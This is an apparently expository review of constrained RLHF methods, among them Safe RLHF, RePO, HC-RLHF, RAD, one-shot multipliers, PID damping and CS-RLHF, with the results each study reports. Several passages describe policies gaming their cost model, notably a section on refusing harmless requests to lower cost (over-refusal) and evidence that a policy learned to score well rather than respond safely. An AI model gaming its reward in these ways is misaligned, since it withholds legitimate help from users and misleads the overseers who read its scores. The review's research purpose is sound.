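Outside this setting, fixed weights can fail completely. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the example of minimizing cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. The answer is x = arcsin ε. If the developer instead minimizes cos x + c · sin x, any weight c below 1 gives x = π/2, which violates the constraint, and any weight above 1 gives x = 0, which is stricter than necessary. No weight gives the right answer, because the solution must be a single value of x rather than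 a blend of two. It is unclear how often this happens with large language models.

Even the right weights may not single out the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. If the weight on one region is above 1 and above the weight on the other, the best policy is to stay in that region forever. If both weights are below 1, the best policy spends half its time at the base, the most the rules of movement allow, and may visit one of the regions too rarely. At the optimal weights, both equal to 1, the agent earns the same reward everywhere, so every policy is equally good.

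A KL penalty breaks such ties, because the exponential formula gives exactly one best policy for any set of multipliers. This weakens one of Moskovitz and colleagues' explanations for their results. They suggest that µ-PPO and ξ-PPO benefited from adjusting the weights and the policy together, and note that fixing the weights at their optimal values doesn't guarantee the right solution. They cite an earlier study, *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023), in which simulated robots trained with fixed multipliers did worse than those trained with the study's own method. But the problem in that study had no penalty for moving away from a starting model. In µ-PPO and ξ-PPO, that penalty is the whole objective, so in theory the optimal fixed weights should lead to the same policy as weights adjusted during training.

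### What thresholds still offer

Weights are equivalent to thresholds only once someone has found the optimal weights, and a threshold is often easier to choose. *LACONIC* (2026), which trains language models to give shorter answers, limits the average number of tokens per response, and a developer can derive that limit from the computing budget. Because the limit applies to the average, hard problems can still get long answers if easy ones get short ones. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes agents that work under several spending budgets. Each budget has its own multiplier, which rises when the share of runs that overspend exceeds a target. Girgis and colleagues also state constraints as rates, such as an agent stepping on lava in at most 1% of cases.

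A score from a reward model has no such natural unit. Huang and colleagues avoid depending on the score's arbitrary zero point by requiring a certain improvement over the starting model, which also cancels the offsets c(x) between prompts. The developer still has to choose the size of that improvement, which requires evidence about the proxy point.

Multipliers also find the weights during a single run. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 of them did. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight, which overshot the target. They note that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight.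 In another test, they wanted a network to use half of its parameters, and finding the right fixed weight took seven full training runs. The multiplier updates added about 5% to the training time in the first task and less than 2% in the second.

This comparison assumes the developer already knows the threshold. For component rewards, finding the proxy point may take several runs, as it did for Moskovitz and colleagues. Ramirez and colleagues concede that fixed penalties may be more suitable for soft preferences and for proxy quantities with no clear threshold. Many component rewards are proxies with no clear threshold, unless the developer has measured where they stop tracking quality.

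The third advantage is that a multiplier can respond to changes during training. As a policy gets better at its main task, the pressure on a constraint may grow or shrink. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that even a multiplier that starts at its optimal value may need to change, because each round only partly optimizes the policy. A changing penalty can also speed up training. *Leash* (2025) uses a multiplier to control the length of answers from two small reasoning models. It reduced token use by about 60% on average without reducing accuracy, and converged faster than a version with a constant penalty.

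### Why the policy and the multipliers can oscillate

The multiplier in the Gaussian example settled smoothly because the step size was small enough for that reward. Suppose instead that the reward has a standard deviation of 2, so the best policy for a multiplier of λ has an average reward of 4λ. With the same threshold of 1.5 and step size of 0.5, a multiplier that starts at 0 alternates between 0 and 0.75 forever, and the average reward alternates between 0 and 3. The mean over any even number of rounds is 1.5, but no single policy has an average reward of 1.5.

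This happens because a multiplier keeps a running total of past errors. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe it as a memory of how far the policy has fallen short so far. If the multiplier never hits its floor of zero, adding up the updates over T rounds gives

average reward over all rounds = θ − ( λ_T − λ₀ ) / ( ηT )

If the multiplier stays bounded, the last term shrinks toward zero as training continues, so the average over all rounds approaches the threshold however much the individual policies swing. Similarly, convergence proofs for dual ascent often guarantee that the averages of the policies and multipliers approach the solution, but not that the last policy does.

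A smaller step size would fix the example above because each round finds the exact best policy for the current multiplier. Real training moves the policy only part of the way. If the standard deviation is 1 again and the average reward moves a tenth of the way toward its best value for that round's multiplier, the multiplier climbs to 3.65 by round 8, when the reward passes 1.5. Holding the reward there takes a multiplier of only 1.5, so the reward keeps rising, peaks at 2.22 in round 14, and then drops to about 1.16 near round 28. Each swing is about half as large as the one before because the KL term keeps pulling the policy back toward the starting model.

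Stooke and colleagues observed the same delay in simulated robots. In control engineering, a controller that responds to the running total of past errors is an integral controller, and a badly tuned one typically oscillates. The multiplier peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the constraint violation does, by which time the policy is already back at the threshold. (A later section covers ways to damp these swings.)

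Without a KL term, the swings may never die down. The *ReLOAD* study includes a task with two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The agent must maximize its average reward v but keep it at or below one half. The Lagrangian is

v − λ( v − ½ ) = ( v − ½ )( 1 − λ ) + ½

The best policy always takes the rewarding action when λ is below 1 and never takes it when λ is above 1. The solution is v = ½ and λ = 1, but nothing pushes v or λ away from these values or holds them there. All-PPO has a similar conflict because its objective contains the same rewards that its constraints limit.

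Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) analyse problems of this form in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. In the case with one variable on each side, x is chosen to maximize xy and y to minimize it, and the solution is x = y = 0. If both variables take gradient steps of size α simultaneously, the squared distance from the solution grows by a factor of 1 + α² at each step. The variables spiral outward, and a smaller step size only slows the spiral.

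Convergence on average helps little if the developer deploys only the last model. The developer could in principle store every policy from the run and pick one at random for each conversation, but some of those policies would violate the constraints. Averaging the policies' parameters doesn't work either, because the resulting network doesn't behave like a mixture of the originals. In the *ReLOAD* experiments, parameter averaging failed even on the task with two actions.

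A developer could easily miss this problem, because averaging training curves over several seeds can hide it. The same study trained a simulated robot to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The averaged curves looked stable, but in individual runs the robot alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which met the limit without any walking. The swings were worst for intermediate thresholds, because a single reward dominates when the threshold is very high or very low. Proxy points are likely to be intermediate, because they lie between the starting model's score and the highest score the policy can reach.

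## How does Safe RLHF trade helpfulness against harmlessness?

*Safe RLHF*, by Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University (2023), introduced a method that trains the policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harmfulness below a limit. A Lagrange multiplier sets the balance between the two. The developer chooses the limit according to how much harm they are willing to accept, whereas Moskovitz and colleagues chose thresholds to keep training from overoptimizing a reward.

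Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict most clearly when a user asks for something dangerous, such as how to become a serial killer, one of the paper's examples. A complete, well-organized answer is more helpful than a refusal that mentions the legal risks, but the refusal is less harmful. An annotator who has to pick the better answer must decide how much each quality counts, and not all annotators will decide the same way.

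### Separate judgements

Safe RLHF avoids that decision by having crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They first check each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violations and self-harm, and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank two answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two answers may both be safe or both be harmful. The scheme comes from BeaverTails, an earlier dataset by largely the same team. Dai and colleagues also released their own annotations as PKU-SafeRLHF, and most later work on the method uses one of these two datasets for training.

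Annotators agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of safety comparisons. When they gave one overall preference instead, agreement fell to 61.65%. The researchers checked a tenth of the labels and approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but less than 80% of the overall preferences.

The team then ran ordinary RLHF on the combined preferences. In GPT-4's comparisons of the answers, helpfulness improved clearly, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. This test changed both the labels and the training method, so it doesn't show how much the separate labels contributed.

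### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness data train a cost model, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. Its loss for a pair of responses is

loss = −log σ( C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂) ) − log σ( s₁ C(x, y₁) ) − log σ( s₂ C(x, y₂) )

where y₁ is the response that the annotator ranked as more harmful. Each s is +1 if the annotator labelled that response harmful and −1 if the label was safe. The first term is the usual comparison loss. The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it.

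Dai and colleagues justify the extra terms by imagining a response y₀ that lies on the boundary between safe and harmful and has a cost of zero. Labelling a response harmful then amounts to ranking it as more harmful than y₀, and the comparison formula gives the probability of that as σ(C(x, y) − 0). A response with a cost of 2 has an 88% chance of a harmful label, and one with a cost of −2 has a 12% chance. Nobody has to write y₀, because each label already gives the result of comparing a response with it.

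The safety labels also remove the arbitrary offsets between prompts that make it hard to set thresholds on ordinary reward models. If the cost model is accurate, zero separates safe from unsafe responses for every prompt. The helpfulness model still has such offsets, but they don't cause problems because training maximizes its score and never compares it with a threshold.

The cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test responses as safe or harmful in the first round of training. This fell to 84.5% in the second round and was 85.9% in the third. The model ranked about three quarters of response pairs correctly in all three rounds.

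To test the design, the team replaced the cost model with the output of a plain safety classifier. Harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4, improved much less, perhaps because a classifier's training does little to separate mildly harmful answers from severely harmful ones. Removing the label terms instead would leave the scores without a meaningful zero. There would then be no way to tell during training whether the policy had met the constraint, and the method would reduce to a weighted sum.

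### From every response to the average

The team's real goal was to maximize average helpfulness subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so they constrained the average instead:

average of C(x, y) + d ≤ 0

The margin d makes the constraint stricter by requiring the average cost to be at most −d. It is meant to control how often the policy gives harmful responses, but it does so only indirectly. Suppose d is 3, the average cost is exactly −3 and costs follow a normal distribution. About 7% of responses have a cost above zero if the standard deviation is 2, and about 27% do if it is 5.

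The multiplier update, given in an appendix to the paper, is

ln λ_new = ln λ + α λ · ( average cost + d )

where α is the step size and the average cost is a moving average over recent batches. This is dual ascent on the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps λ positive without a floor at zero. The extra factor of λ on the right comes from the chain rule, and it makes small multipliers slow to react. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 2 above the limit, a multiplier of 1 grows by 8% in one update, but a multiplier of 0.1 grows by only 0.8%. If the multiplier has shrunk during a long safe stretch, it will respond slowly to a new violation.

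The policy then trains on the helpfulness reward minus λ times the cost, divided by 1 + λ. The weights on the two scores therefore always add up to 1 in size. Dai and colleagues put half of the KL penalty into the reward and half into the cost. If k is the logarithm of the ratio between the current policy's probability and the starting model's, the combined signal is

[ r − (β/2)k − λ( c + (β/2)k ) ] / (1 + λ) = ( r − λc ) / (1 + λ) − (β/2)k

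so the KL penalty keeps the same coefficient however large the multiplier becomes. The multiplier itself works like a price, the amount of helpfulness reward that training will give up to lower the cost by one unit. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, call it a shadow price for harmfulness.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

The experiments started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model that gave harmful answers to about half of the evaluation prompts. In each of three rounds, the current policy answered a set of prompts, crowdworkers annotated the answers, and the team trained new reward and cost models before running reinforcement learning. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest policy and added the prompts that exposed weaknesses to the set. The limit on average cost was 0 in the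 first round and −3 in the other two.

Human annotators labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round of Safe RLHF. The team also calculated Elo scores from pairwise comparisons of the models' answers by humans and GPT-4.

| Change in Elo, Alpaca-7B to round three | Human judges | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +363.86 | +244.91 |
| Harmlessness | +237.98 | +268.31 |

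On the usual Elo scale, the human scores imply that judges would prefer the final model about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. In the third round, the policy was already safe enough, and training mostly raised helpfulness while harmlessness stayed about the same, as should happen when the multiplier falls.

The attacks, the new annotations and the retrained models all contributed to these gains, and the comparison with Alpaca-7B can't separate their effects from that of the constraint.

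A comparison with fixed weights comes closer to isolating the effect of adjusting the weight during training, as Safe RLHF does. The team trained policies on R(x, y) − ν C(x, y), where R is the helpfulness reward and C is the harmfulness cost, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared their answers with Alpaca-7B's. The two lowest weights favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but improved on Alpaca-7B less than Safe RLHF did.

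This comparison may not show that the multiplier works better than a fixed weight, for two reasons. First, with a KL penalty, the right fixed weight would in theory lead to the same policy as the multiplier, and the team tested no weights between 0.5 and 1 or between 1 and 2. Second, the fixed-weight formula lacks the division by 1 + λ. Unless the team adjusted the KL coefficient for each run, a weight of 100 would have made the KL penalty almost negligible, so the extreme runs may have gone wrong for a reason unrelated to the balance between the two scores.

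### An acceptable level is not a proxy point

The threshold in Safe RLHF only defines what is acceptable. Dai and colleagues did not measure where either score stops correlating with quality, so training can still overoptimize both.

The helpfulness reward is more vulnerable to over-optimization than the cost, because training keeps pushing it up throughout the run. Only the KL penalty and an added loss on ordinary instruction data restrain the policy. The pressure to lower the cost eases once the average cost is below the limit, but the cost model may stop measuring harm accurately before the policy reaches that point. Raising the margin d to make the policy safer also pushes it further into the region where the cost model's scores may be wrong.

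Retraining the reward and cost models in every round probably helped limit overoptimization. Gao and colleagues traced most overoptimization to responses unlike any the reward model had been trained on, and each new round of annotation covered the latest policy's responses. Human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness also improved, which is good evidence that better scores still corresponded to better responses in these three rounds.

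Another team's results are less reassuring. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, evaluated Alpaca-7B before and after Safe RLHF. The share of safe responses rose from 44.0% to 90.6% according to a cost model, but only from 23.7% to 51.2% according to GPT-4. The gap grew from 20 to 39 percentage points, possibly because the policy had partly learned to score well on the cost model rather than to respond safely. However, GPT-4 judged responses to mostly different prompts, and those responses may have been harder to make safe.

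### A safe average can hide harmful responses

The main objection to Safe RLHF is that it limits the average cost, so harmless responses can offset harmful ones. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation". In their example, a policy gives one response with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero, but the second response is still harmful. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B with Safe RLHF, the average cost was −6.92, yet 23% of responses had a cost above zero.

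RePO, an alternative to Safe RLHF, replaces each cost with max(C, 0) before averaging. A response with a cost of −10 then counts the same as one with a cost of 0, so it can't offset the cost of a harmful response. In each batch, safe responses train the policy on helpfulness alone, and harmful ones train it on both helpfulness and cost. (A later section covers other rules that switch between scores, including the one used for Llama 2.) The weight on the penalty can rise to a cap but never falls. In the RePO paper's tests on Llama-3.2-3B, the cost model rated 91.5% of RePO's responses safe, compared with 76.7% for Safe RLHF. GPT-4 rated 68.6% of RePO's responses safe and 45.9% of Safe RLHF's. The average reward, which measures helpfulness, ended slightly above the starting model's with RePO and 1.2 points below it with Safe RLHF.

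#### High-confidence constraints

A related worry is that even the average may be wrong, because training estimates it from a limited number of responses. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with HC-RLHF. During training, the constraint is

average cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

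where τ is the threshold and K depends on the number of samples and the confidence required. Afterwards, the trained policy answers prompts that the developers held back, and a t-test gives an upper bound on its average cost. If that bound is above the threshold, the method returns no policy at all. Under the test's assumptions, the chance of returning a policy whose true average is too high is at most δ, which the developer chooses.

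In effect, HC-RLHF computes the margin that Dai and colleagues set by hand. Suppose δ is 10%, each training batch has 64 responses, the final test has 4,000, and costs have a standard deviation of 5. With HC-RLHF's settings, K is about 0.69, so the average cost in training has to be about 3.4 below the threshold. In the final test it has to be only about 0.1 below, because 4,000 responses give a more precise estimate.

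In 30 runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with δ at 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that broke the constraint. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%. On Llama-3.2-3B, with one run at each of five thresholds from 0 to −12, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts. It preferred HC-RLHF's answer for helpfulness in 55% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 30%. For harmlessness, it preferred HC-RLHF's in 46% and Safe RLHF's in 29%.

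The guarantee still concerns the average cost, so Peng and colleagues' objection still applies. A policy whose costs are split between −10 and 5 would easily pass the final test. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. In addition, Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels, so its zero is arbitrary. An average below zero therefore doesn't mean that annotators would call the typical response safe.

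#### Constraints on the whole distribution

RAD, from Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replaces the average with a constraint on the whole distribution of costs. Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of the policy's responses stay below, and Q₀(q) the same for the starting model. The constraint is

∫₀¹ w(q) · max( 0, Q₀(q) − Q(q) ) dq ≥ κ

The integral adds up how much the policy has lowered the cost at each point of the distribution, from its safest responses to its most harmful. The developer chooses the weights w(q) to set how much each part of the distribution matters. For example, if all the weight is on the worst tenth of responses, the constraint applies to their average cost, which is called conditional value at risk (CVaR) in finance.

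The choice of weights matters because the formula leaves out any part of the distribution that has become worse. Suppose training lowers the cost by 12 for the safest 90% of responses and raises it by 20 for the worst 10%. With equal weights, the integral is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which satisfies the constraint at the team's setting of κ = 10 even though the worst responses are now much more harmful. If all the weight is on the worst 10%, the integral is 0 and the constraint fails. The paper's guarantee applies only if no part of the distribution has become worse, which the team says is usually almost true by the end of training.

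The team tested seven weightings on Qwen2.5-3B, three times each, and gave Safe RLHF a comparable limit of −10 on average cost. They used the trained cost model to measure the share of safe responses to BeaverTails prompts. GPT-4o-mini compared each version's answers with Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training.

| Weighting | Safe responses | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
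|---|---|---|---|
| Worst tenth only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Exponential, rising toward the worst | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| Power, rising toward the worst | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Wang, rising toward the worst | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Linear, rising toward the worst | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Around the 90th percentile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |

Safe RLHF gave safe responses 93% of the time, compared with 55% for the starting model. RAD's constraint on the whole distribution gave no advantage over Safe RLHF when it used equal weights. The versions that did better put more weight on the most harmful responses, but their lead was small, and several of the HarmBench figures varied by about ten percentage points between runs. RAD also used a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than the PPO in Safe RLHF, so the constraint may not account for the whole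 difference.

Greater safety sometimes came with less helpfulness. The CVaR version, the linear version and the one focused on the 90th percentile all won fewer comparisons on the helpfulness reward than Safe RLHF, while the other weightings were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. The CVaR version also had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, although its cost was lower in the worst tenth of cases.

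### Refusal as a way to game the score

The simplest way for a policy to lower its cost is to refuse. Refusing is often the right response to a harmful request, but a cost model can also assign a low cost to refusing a harmless one. Overoptimizing a harmlessness score therefore tends to produce over-refusal, in which the policy turns down harmless requests. Constraining the average cost adds a further incentive to refuse, because each very safe refusal lowers the average and leaves room for a harmful answer elsewhere. As a result, the same policy can be too cautious on some prompts and dangerous on others.

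Safe RLHF counters over-refusal by including prompts unrelated to safety in training and by using a helpfulness reward, which is usually higher for a real answer than for a refusal. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, also mix harmless prompts into training to keep the policy from collapsing into refusals, but they argue that the deeper problem lies in how models reason before they answer. They tested four open models on 1,000 harmful prompts and found that the models seldom considered a harmful reading of the request. When the models did consider one, their final answers tended to be harmful. Refusing an ambiguous request therefore makes sense for a model that can't safely reason through what the request might mean.

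On harmful prompts, their remedy rewards the reasoning more if a moderation tool rates it as harmful, up to a cap of 0.3, and rewards the final answer more if the tool rates it as safe. On harmless prompts, it rewards the whole response for helpfulness.

Adding the two rewards together failed. The answers soon became about as safe as they could be, but the reasoning kept becoming more harmful, even on harmless prompts, where helpfulness fell. Kim and Kumar then skipped responses whose answers already had the highest safety score. This made the reasoning less harmful, because safe reasoning and safe answers were correlated in the starting model. Training succeeded once the reasoning and the answer had separate GRPO advantages, each applied only to the tokens in that part, much as in fine-grained RLHF.

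The team measured how often the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, resisted attacks and how often it answered harmless questions that look dangerous. They combined the two rates into one score.

| Training | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Competing rewards, separate for reasoning and answer (SEAR) | 0.930 |
| Competing rewards, added together | 0.910 |
| Reward for safe answers only | 0.892 |

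The combined score is a quadratic mean (the square root of the average of the squared rates), so it can be fairly high even when one rate is very low. A model that resisted every attack by refusing everything would still score 0.71. The small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence of how much over-refusal declined. In a separate test, the team replaced the start of each model's reasoning with harmful text. On one set of harmful prompts, SEAR's answers had an average safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.869 for the model trained only on safe answers. These scores came from the same moderation tool that supplied the training rewards. The method's obvious drawback is that it deliberately produces harmful reasoning, which a developer would have to keep from users.

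### Extending the method to images

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, applied the approach to models that take both images and text. They built a dataset, BeaverTails-V, with separate helpfulness and safety preferences and three grades of harm: minor, moderate and severe. The cost model needed more data than the reward model. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model ranked 82.2% of pairs correctly and the cost model 54.5%, barely better than guessing. With 15,000, the cost model reached 79.3%.

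Ordinary multiplier updates could make the model collapse, so the team capped the multiplier. During training, it quickly rose to the cap, stayed there while harmful responses became rarer, then oscillated and finally fell to zero. With fixed weights, the results depended heavily on the weight chosen, and extreme values produced gibberish. With the capped multiplier, the final policy won about 70% of comparisons with the starting model on both helpfulness and safety, whatever the multiplier's initial value. The paper reports overall gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness, with GPT-4o as the judge. Training on safety alone made the models even safer in many of the tests, but usually reduced helpfulness.

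## Can the constrained problem be solved without unstable multipliers?

When the policy and the multiplier oscillate in response to each other, the final policy depends on when the run stops. It may be too harmful if the multiplier is too low at that point, or refuse too much if the multiplier is too high. Researchers have tried to avoid this by computing the multiplier before training, damping its movements, replacing it with a fixed penalty, or handling each reward in a separate step.

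### Computing the multiplier before training

With a KL penalty, the best policy for any given multiplier has a known formula, which reweights the starting model's responses by an exponential of their scores. Huang and colleagues substitute this formula into the Lagrangian, which leaves a function of the multiplier alone:

D(λ) = β · E_x[ ln E_y[ exp( ( r(x, y) + λ( g(x, y) − g₀ − b ) ) / β ) ] ]

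Here r is the helpfulness reward, g is a safety score (higher is safer), g₀ is the starting model's average safety score, and b is the required improvement. E_x averages over prompts and E_y over the starting model's responses. A developer can therefore estimate the whole function from one batch of scored samples, without training anything.

The slope of D at any λ is the safety improvement that the best policy for that multiplier would achieve, minus b. The second derivative is a variance divided by β, so it is never negative and D is convex. At the minimum, the predicted improvement equals b, unless D already slopes upward at λ = 0. In that case the constraint is met without any weight, so the multiplier is 0.

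For example, suppose β is 1 and half of the starting model's responses to a prompt are answers with r = 2 and g = −1, while the other half are refusals with r = 0 and g = 1. The average safety score is 0, and raising it by 0.5 requires three refusals for every answer. Reweighting makes the odds of a refusal e^(2λ − 2), and setting this to 3 gives a multiplier of λ = 1.55. With λ = 0, only 12% of responses would be refusals.

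Huang and colleagues then train the policy once on r + λg, which is why they call the method one-shot. They use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses without reinforcement learning. Its loss is

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x) ) )

where y₁ is the preferred response. This is the usual reward-model loss with β log(π/π₀) in place of the reward. The team generates the preferences artificially, using the combined score to set the probability that each response wins.

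Constrained DPO, which Liu, Sun and Zheng proposed in 2024, also uses this loss but still alternates between updating the policy and the multiplier, so each multiplier update requires another round of policy training. Huang and colleagues also point out that the method lets the multiplier become negative. This turns an "at least" constraint into an equality, which may not be what the developer wanted.

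To test the one-shot method, they sampled 128 responses from Alpaca-7B to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. They computed multipliers for eight safety margins and trained a model with each. The table shows five of the eight.

| Multiplier | Predicted safety improvement | Measured improvement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
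| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions were within the measured interval, and the other two models were slightly safer than predicted. In evaluations by GPT-4 Turbo, the one-shot models were safer than plain DPO and an early Safe RLHF model at any given level of helpfulness. Each model took about 15 hours to train on one GPU. The experiments had only one constraint, so they don't show how well the predictions hold with several.

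The number of responses per prompt mattered more than the number of prompts. About 600 prompts were enough, but with fewer than 100 responses each, the multiplier estimate was too high when the margins were strict. Reweighting a sample can't make its average safer than its safest response, so a small sample makes strict margins look harder to reach than they are.

Inaccurate scores are a more serious problem. The paper proves that the true improvement falls short of b by at most a multiple of ε, the safety model's typical error when it compares two of the starting model's responses. The multiple grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. If scores are normally distributed, as in the earlier Gaussian example, the multiple is (1 + e^K)/√2, where K is the KL divergence. This is about 2.9 when K = 1.125 and more than 2,100 when K = 8. The guarantee is therefore weak for policies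 far from the starting model, where overoptimization is most likely.

### A guarantee for a fixed set of comparisons

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study what a developer can guarantee using only a fixed set of human comparisons. Two groups of people compare the same responses, and the policy should maximize the first group's average reward while keeping the average reward of the second, protected group above a minimum. The method fits a reward for each group and then optimizes only the multiplier, since the exponential formula gives the policy. The paper bounds how far the resulting policy can violate the true constraint.

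The proof assumes a finite set of responses, all of which the starting model sometimes gives. It also assumes that each reward is a linear function of known features and that averages over prompts and responses can be computed exactly. These conditions may hold when a system chooses from a short list of candidate answers, but Latham and Moharrami acknowledge that exact computation is a substantial assumption for open-ended text. The bound can also be very loose. In its basic form, raising the limit on reward size from 1 to 3 multiplies the number of comparisons it requires for the same accuracy by about 1,800.

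A more practical result is a test of whether the minimum is attainable. The developer takes the policy that always gives the response with the highest estimated reward for the protected group, and subtracts the possible estimation error from that policy's average estimated reward. If the result is above the minimum, some policy can satisfy the constraint. Moskovitz and colleagues had no such test when they raised both of their thresholds by 10%, possibly beyond what their policy could reach.

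### Damping the updates

Other methods keep the multiplier moving but try to stop it from overshooting. Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the running total of past violations, which makes the update a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

λ = max( 0, K_I · total of past violations + K_P · current violation + K_D · latest increase in violation )

The proportional term, with gain K_P, shrinks as soon as the violation does. The derivative term, with gain K_D, raises the multiplier when the cost is rising, even before the cost crosses the limit.

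In the earlier example of a slow-moving policy, ordinary dual ascent overshot the threshold of 1.5 and reached 2.22. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 2 lowers the peak to 1.67. However, full PID control gives the developer two more numbers to tune, and its derivative term can amplify random differences between batches. Stooke and colleagues tested PID control on simulated robots, not on language models.

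Li and colleagues instead use a look-ahead method called optimistic primal-dual. In each round, the policy and the multiplier first take a trial step, each using the other's trial value from the previous round. Both then return to their values at the start of the round and take the real step, each using the other's new trial value. An extra KL penalty keeps each policy close to the previous one.

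In their example of maximizing and minimizing xy, ordinary updates with a step size of 0.1 increase the squared distance from the solution by 1% per step, while updates with the look-ahead eventually shrink it by about 1% per step. The look-ahead is closely related to PID control because the trial multiplier is the running total of violations with the latest one counted twice. Apart from the floor at zero, this is a proportional-integral controller with equal gains.

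Li and colleagues prove that the last policy, and not just the average over the run, converges to the best solution. The proof makes three assumptions:

- Some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare.
- The rewards are bounded.
- The starting model gives every possible response a nonzero probability.

It also requires each update to find the exact best policy, which is impossible for a large neural network. For real networks, the paper proves only that the last policy ends up near the solution, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and on how well the network can represent the ideal policy. The look-ahead should help most when the KL penalty is weak, because a strong penalty already damps the swings.

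### A fixed penalty for violations

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, remove the changing multiplier altogether. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximizes

average reward − λ · max( 0, average cost − d )

where λ is fixed and d is the limit on cost. Unlike the penalty in a weighted sum, this one disappears once the policy is within the limit.

In theory, a fixed penalty works if it is large enough. In the Gaussian example, the correct multiplier was 1.5. Any fixed penalty of 1.5 or more would also give an average reward of exactly 1.5, because raising the average further gains nothing, whereas a weight of 3 in a weighted sum would push the average to 3. The paper proves that the average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. (The proof needs the best permitted policy to have a non-negative average reward.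 Otherwise the penalty may have to be twice as large.) In practice, the penalty switches fully on or off depending on the average cost of each batch, so training can jitter around the limit.

CS-RLHF also has a new cost model, a classifier trained on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, with no comparisons between responses. To separate the effects of the two changes, Pandit and colleagues trained a policy with each combination of cost model and training objective. Human evaluators judged the policies' responses to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a set of requests designed to get around safety training.

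| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Changing multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Changing multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The fixed penalty alone raised the share of safe responses by 10.5 percentage points and the new cost model alone by 14. Together they raised it by 34.5 points, more than the sum of the separate gains. WildGuard, an independent safety classifier, ranked the four policies in the same order.

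The size of the penalty mattered more than the theory suggests. With penalties between 3 and 10, about half of the responses to jailbreak prompts were still unsafe. At 30, every response was within the safe range, but many had low helpfulness scores because training had also suppressed borderline responses that were safe and useful. The main experiments used 20.

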